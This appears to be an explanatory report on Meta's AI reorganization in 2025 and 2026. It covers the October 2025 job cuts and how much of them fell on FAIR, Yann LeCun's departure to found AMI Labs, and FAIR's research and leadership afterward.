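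Wang led TBD Lab, short for "to be determined". It took charge of Meta's large language models, including Llama, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*. Friedman's team would turn research into products, and MSL Infra would run the infrastructure. At FAIR, the fourth team, Fergus managed operations and LeCun led long-term research, according to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*.

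Wang also dissolved AGI Foundations, and the people who had taken Llama over from FAIR lost it too. Al-Dahle and his co-leader, Amir Frenkel, moved to what Capital Brief calls strategic MSL initiatives and reported to Wang. When GenAI's models disappointed Zuckerberg, he let Wang break up what remained of that organization, while FAIR kept its name, its head and its place as a research lab. This complicates the claim that Zuckerberg simply valued GenAI above FAIR.

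FAIR's research became more closely tied to Meta's main models. The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang* describes a plan for FAIR to remain the company's main research hub and develop ideas that Meta could later use to train larger models. In practice, those were TBD Lab's models. Wang wanted close links among all four teams to speed up research and development.

Meijer had argued for links of this kind, which could also have helped address LeCun's complaint that the rest of Meta failed to pursue FAIR's ideas. But the arrangement favored research that could go straight into a language model, such as a better way to select training data, over work like JEPA, LeCun's alternative to language models. Researchers who wanted TBD Lab to use their work had a reason to choose problems that suited the lab, even if nobody told them to.

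LeCun's new reporting line added to that pressure. Cox had overseen both FAIR and GenAI without running either day to day. Wang, LeCun's new boss, also ran TBD Lab, which could compete with FAIR for chips and researchers.

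## The October 2025 job cuts and what became of FAIR

On 22 October 2025, less than four months after Zuckerberg created MSL, Meta told staff that it was cutting about 600 of the division's jobs. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) broke the news, based on a memo from Wang. Meta cut jobs at FAIR and in its AI product and infrastructure teams. It spared TBD Lab, which was still hiring and had recently recruited Ananya Kumar from OpenAI and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. Meta confirmed the cuts the same day, according to Virginia Business' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025).

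Buntz (2025), in *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers*, put MSL's staff at just under 3,000 after the cuts. Fox Business' *Meta cuts 600 jobs amid AI expansion push* gave almost the same figure for MSL's staff when Meta announced the cuts. Meta cut between a sixth and a fifth of MSL, depending on which is right.

Employees in the United States were to learn by 7 a.m. Pacific time whether they had lost their jobs. Those laid off immediately lost access to internal systems and began what Meta called a "non-working notice period", which ran until 21 November. In Washington state, the jobs ended on 22 December. Buntz reported severance of 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service.

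Wang encouraged these employees to apply for other jobs at Meta, writing that "we need their skills in other parts of the company". Meta expected most of them to find another job there. If they did, far fewer than 600 people left the company, and some of FAIR's researchers may have moved to other teams.

### How much of the cut fell on FAIR

Some readers thought all 600 job cuts were at FAIR. Neowin's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs from FAIR and other AI divisions* opened with that claim, then listed the product and infrastructure teams that had also lost jobs. Meta has not published FAIR's share of the cuts.

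Large American employers generally have to notify the state before a mass layoff, and Meta's notice to Washington covered 101 jobs. GeekWire found AI researchers, software engineers and data scientists on the list, along with product managers, privacy specialists and compliance analysts. FOX 13 Seattle's *Meta layoffs to hit Seattle, Bellevue, and Redmond* (2025) lists the AI Assistant Group and the Meta AI Studio Group, evidently product teams, among the affected departments. Meta also notified California of at least 318 job losses at its Menlo Park headquarters. The two notices account for about 70 percent of the 600 job cuts, but the totals do not separate FAIR from the other teams.

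The only hint of the lab's share comes from SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs*, which cites a New York Times report that the cuts fell mostly on FAIR. If that means more than half, and FAIR still had the roughly 1,000 people it had in April, the lab lost at least 30 percent of its staff, or about 300 people, and the rest of MSL lost no more than about 15 percent. An even cut would have taken 170 to 200 people from FAIR. The mix of jobs cut in Washington state gives some reason to doubt the higher figure, but the offices there may not resemble the rest of the division.

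### Why Meta made the cuts

Wang explained the cuts by saying that MSL had too many people. With a smaller team, he wrote, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would have more responsibility. Axios reported that Meta considered its older AI teams too bureaucratic.

This argument makes sense for products, since a new feature in an AI assistant may need agreement from engineers, privacy staff, lawyers and the people who run the servers. It fits exploratory research less well. One former researcher recalled that starting a project at the old FAIR took little more than a pitch to a manager. Perhaps FAIR's projects needed more approvals by 2025, after several reorganizations and Cox's call for a consistent legal and policy process. If so, the approvals were the problem, and Meta could have dropped them without cutting research jobs.

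Some of the people cut had also barely had time to become part of any bureaucracy. SlashGear quotes one who had joined as a new graduate on 18 August, about nine weeks earlier. Wang could answer that he was concerned about the number of people, not how long they had been there, but then it is odd that Meta was still adding new graduates in August.

People inside Meta gave CNBC another reason for the cuts, which Buntz repeats. They considered the AI unit "bloated" and said that FAIR and the product teams were competing for compute. Wang's group had inherited an oversized organization when it arrived from Scale AI. Laying off researchers leaves fewer people sharing the same chips. If compute was short, the cuts would have helped TBD Lab even if they didn't speed up decisions.

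Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR who lost his job in the cuts, gave a similar account three weeks later. In an interview with the Chinese video channel Silicon Valley 101, he said that limited compute had caused conflicts inside Meta as language models became the industry's main concern. The Star headlined its report of the interview *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025), but in the report Tian blames the shortage for the conflicts and not directly for the layoffs.

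Tian had been a director at the lab until that October, whereas most of the former employees who spoke to Goldman had left before 2024. He had just lost his job and may have felt aggrieved, but his account and those of CNBC's sources make it hard to dismiss the former employees' complaints about compute as nostalgia. How much compute FAIR actually received is still unknown.

In the same interview Tian questioned scaling laws, the formulas that developers use to predict how much a model will improve with more data, parameters and compute. If those formulas are unreliable, a company short of chips has more to gain from new ideas and should be slower to lay off researchers. This view suited Tian's interests as a research director, but it also conflicted with the strategy behind MSL, which depended on very large training runs.

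The quality of Meta's models mattered too. Axios reported that Zuckerberg had grown worried months earlier that the company's AI teams were not producing breakthroughs or better performance. By late October, Llama 4 models ranked in the 80s and 90s for general text on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. GenAI had built Llama 4, so the cuts at FAIR were partly a result of another team's failure. But FAIR was responsible for producing breakthroughs, so Zuckerberg may also have been worried about the lab.

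Meta cut jobs in three of MSL's four teams, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025) reported. Two of the three did no exploratory research, and the people dismissed included some who worked on Meta's AI assistant, so an objection to research without a product in view cannot be the only reason for the layoffs. But Meta exempted TBD Lab, so it was not just applying a percentage across the division.

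TBD Lab was very small. Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* described a couple of dozen researchers working near Zuckerberg's desk that September, in an area that required a special badge. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) noted that they included many of the highly paid new recruits. Sparing so few people barely affected how many jobs Meta could cut elsewhere, but it showed which work came first. The cuts look like a trimming of everything outside TBD Lab. They would also amount to a judgment against FAIR in particular if it lost people at a much higher rate than the product teams, but that can't be determined without FAIR's share of the cuts, which is missing.

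TBD Lab was protected from the cuts, but not everyone there stayed long. In September 2026, less than a year after Axios reported Tulloch's arrival, news came out that he was leaving. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and the assistant built on them.

### LeCun leaves for AMI Labs

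On 11 November, twenty days after the cuts, Fortune cited a Financial Times report that LeCun planned to leave Meta and was in early talks to raise money for a start-up. The start-up would build "world models", systems that learn how the world behaves from video and spatial data and can then predict the results of an action. LeCun confirmed on LinkedIn that he would leave at the end of the year.

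In announcing his departure, LeCun called FAIR's impact on Meta, the field and the wider technology community "spectacular", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, and named the lab's creation as his proudest non-technical achievement. His new company, AMI Labs, would continue the research on AMI that he had pursued with colleagues at FAIR and elsewhere, with Meta as a partner. It later raised $1.03 billion, which gave his program a budget that Wang did not control.

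In April, LeCun claimed "a new beginning" for FAIR because he expected the lab to return to AMI. Seven months later, he was raising money to do the same research outside Meta. This is the strongest evidence from 2025 against his claim, because few people were better placed to judge whether Meta would support the research.

His exit is weaker evidence about the rest of FAIR. A scientist who can raise a billion dollars may prefer to run his own company even if his employer treats him well, and researchers in computer vision or neuroscience could carry on without him. The partnership also suggests that Meta still saw some value in his ideas. Meta may benefit from long-term research that somebody else pays for, which is close to Meijer's view that such work belongs outside companies like Meta.

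LeCun was blunter after he left Meta. Windows Central reported that he called Wang young and inexperienced. He said that when he joined, Meta was a "tabula rasa with a carte blanche", where he could do research without worrying about a profitable product and money "was clearly not going to be a problem". He also said that Zuckerberg asked him to develop a language model after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and that he agreed on condition that it would be open and free.

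According to that last recollection, Zuckerberg asked for Llama. If so, even the old FAIR took some direction from the top, contrary to the usual account of Llama as a product of researchers' curiosity. But Meta released Llama less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, and its researchers had already built OPT-175B and Galactica, so they had probably begun work on a successor before Zuckerberg's request. The request may have sped up that work or given it a higher priority.

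LeCun also said that many people had already left Meta and predicted that many of those remaining would follow, according to eWeek's *AI Godfather Slams Meta's $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss*. He was talking about the aftermath of Llama 4, so the remark concerns the people who built that model more than the scientists at FAIR.

His farewell post and later interviews differ sharply in tone, but both may be sincere, since he praised what FAIR had achieved since 2013 and criticized what Meta's leaders did in 2025. He also had reason to be polite while he still worked there and was arranging a partnership, and reason to be critical once he needed to persuade investors and researchers that Meta was on the wrong path.

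### FAIR in 2026

Meta still uses the FAIR name. In May 2026, after LeCun had left, Meta's research page described a "Meta FAIR team" that aimed to achieve his goal of AMI and so "accelerate the potential of future Meta products". But the page may have been out of date. Its featured project was Segment Anything 2 (SAM 2), a model that selects objects in pictures and video, and Meta had released newer models in the same series by then.

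Rob Fergus, who replaced Pineau in May 2025, appears to still run the lab, since no later change of leader is known. LeCun, his most famous colleague, left within months of Fergus's arrival.

FAIR researchers released papers in November and December 2025 on reading images, invisible watermarks for pictures and video, and training models to behave safely. They must have done much of that work before the October cuts, so the papers show little about what the smaller lab could do.

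On 26 March 2026, Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) announced a model of the human brain, which The Daily Pac's *Meta Releases TRIBE v2* (2026) credits to FAIR. Brain researchers usually study one region at a time, such as an area that responds to faces or to motion. TRIBE v2 takes in video, sound and text together. It matches the internal representations of AI models to recordings of brain activity, and can then predict how a person's brain will respond in a functional MRI scan, which tracks activity through changes in blood flow. The model has no obvious product use. Five months after the cuts, FAIR was still finishing exploratory research unrelated to the race to build larger language models.

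It is now less clear who owns other work connected with FAIR. In November 2025, Meta released two SAM 3D models, one for reconstructing objects and scenes and one for estimating the shape of human bodies. In December it released SAM Audio, which can isolate one sound from a mixture when the user describes it, points to its source in a video or marks when it occurs. FAIR began the SAM series, but the paper on SAM 3, the main model, is under the name of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Outsiders who count papers under the FAIR name could therefore think output had fallen when only the label had changed.

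The series also shows that FAIR's research still reaches users. AI Engineer's profile of the lab, which drew on company sources checked in August 2026, says that a business called Alta had processed more than 20 million images with SAM. The profile also lists a talk on teaching AI agents to run computer commands and learn from the results. That subject is much closer than brain scans to the interests of the rest of MSL, so the lab seems to have kept some variety in its research.

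Meta's next round of layoffs, in May 2026, was far larger, cutting about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of a workforce that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put at 78,000. An earlier internal plan would have shrunk many teams by 60 percent through layoffs and transfers, on the assumption that AI would let the remaining staff do the same work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* relays a Reuters report that Zuckerberg backed away from that plan the night before the first layoffs. No figure for FAIR has emerged. The cuts were company-wide, and Meta's reasoning did not depend on any view of exploratory research.

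Meta meanwhile kept adding groups to support its main models. Fortune (2026) reported that in March Meta set up an applied AI engineering group to supply data that would improve the models faster. The group was led by Maher Saba, a vice president who reported to Bosworth. Many observers saw this as a hedge, with Saba's group handling products while Wang pursued longer-term research on superintelligence. In 2023, the long-term research would have been FAIR's job.

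Zuckerberg and Wang gave their own account of MSL in October 2026 in *Muse Wonder*, a Cheeky Pint (2026) podcast episode named after Meta's newest model. The show notes describe MSL's creation as a "complete talent reboot". If that is accurate, the hiring in summer 2025 and the layoffs that October were part of the same plan, which was partly intended to replace people, although Wang had written only about reducing their number in his memo.

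Zuckerberg also recalled that at the end of 2025, when Meta was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the new models, he asked Wang, "are you sure this is going to work?" So Meta was willing to spend heavily on research with an uncertain result. It took that risk on models for a specific purpose, which Zuckerberg described as being good personal agents (assistants that carry out tasks for their users).

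In one of his examples, Zuckerberg trains in mixed martial arts on camera and gets coaching from Muse in the one-minute breaks between rounds. Muse picks still images from the video, writes code to process them and generates feedback, such as that he has too much weight on his back leg. He said Meta had trained the models on a lot of visual data for uses like this. Commenting on someone's balance is much easier than planning actions in an unfamiliar place, so LeCun may still be right about the harder problem. But Meta could now sell products that deal with the physical world without waiting for JEPA, so it had less commercial reason to fund an alternative.

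In June 2026 Meta hired Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as vice president of AI research. Song's remit covered safety and security and did not include Pineau's former job as head of FAIR, although headlines called Song the company's new AI research chief. Song argued that AI should add to what people can do and that many benchmarks were irrelevant to companies struggling to show a return on their spending (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). Song also said that agents must be shown to complete useful work (Jungco, 2026, *Meta’s New AI Research Chief Says AI Agents Must Prove Real Value*).

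These standards are reasonable for a product, but they would have ruled out much of what FAIR did in its first decade. They may not have shaped Meta's research for long. That October, Semafor reported that Meta had parted with the people it hired from Virtue AI, a security company that Song co-founded. If Song was among them, the appointment lasted about four months.
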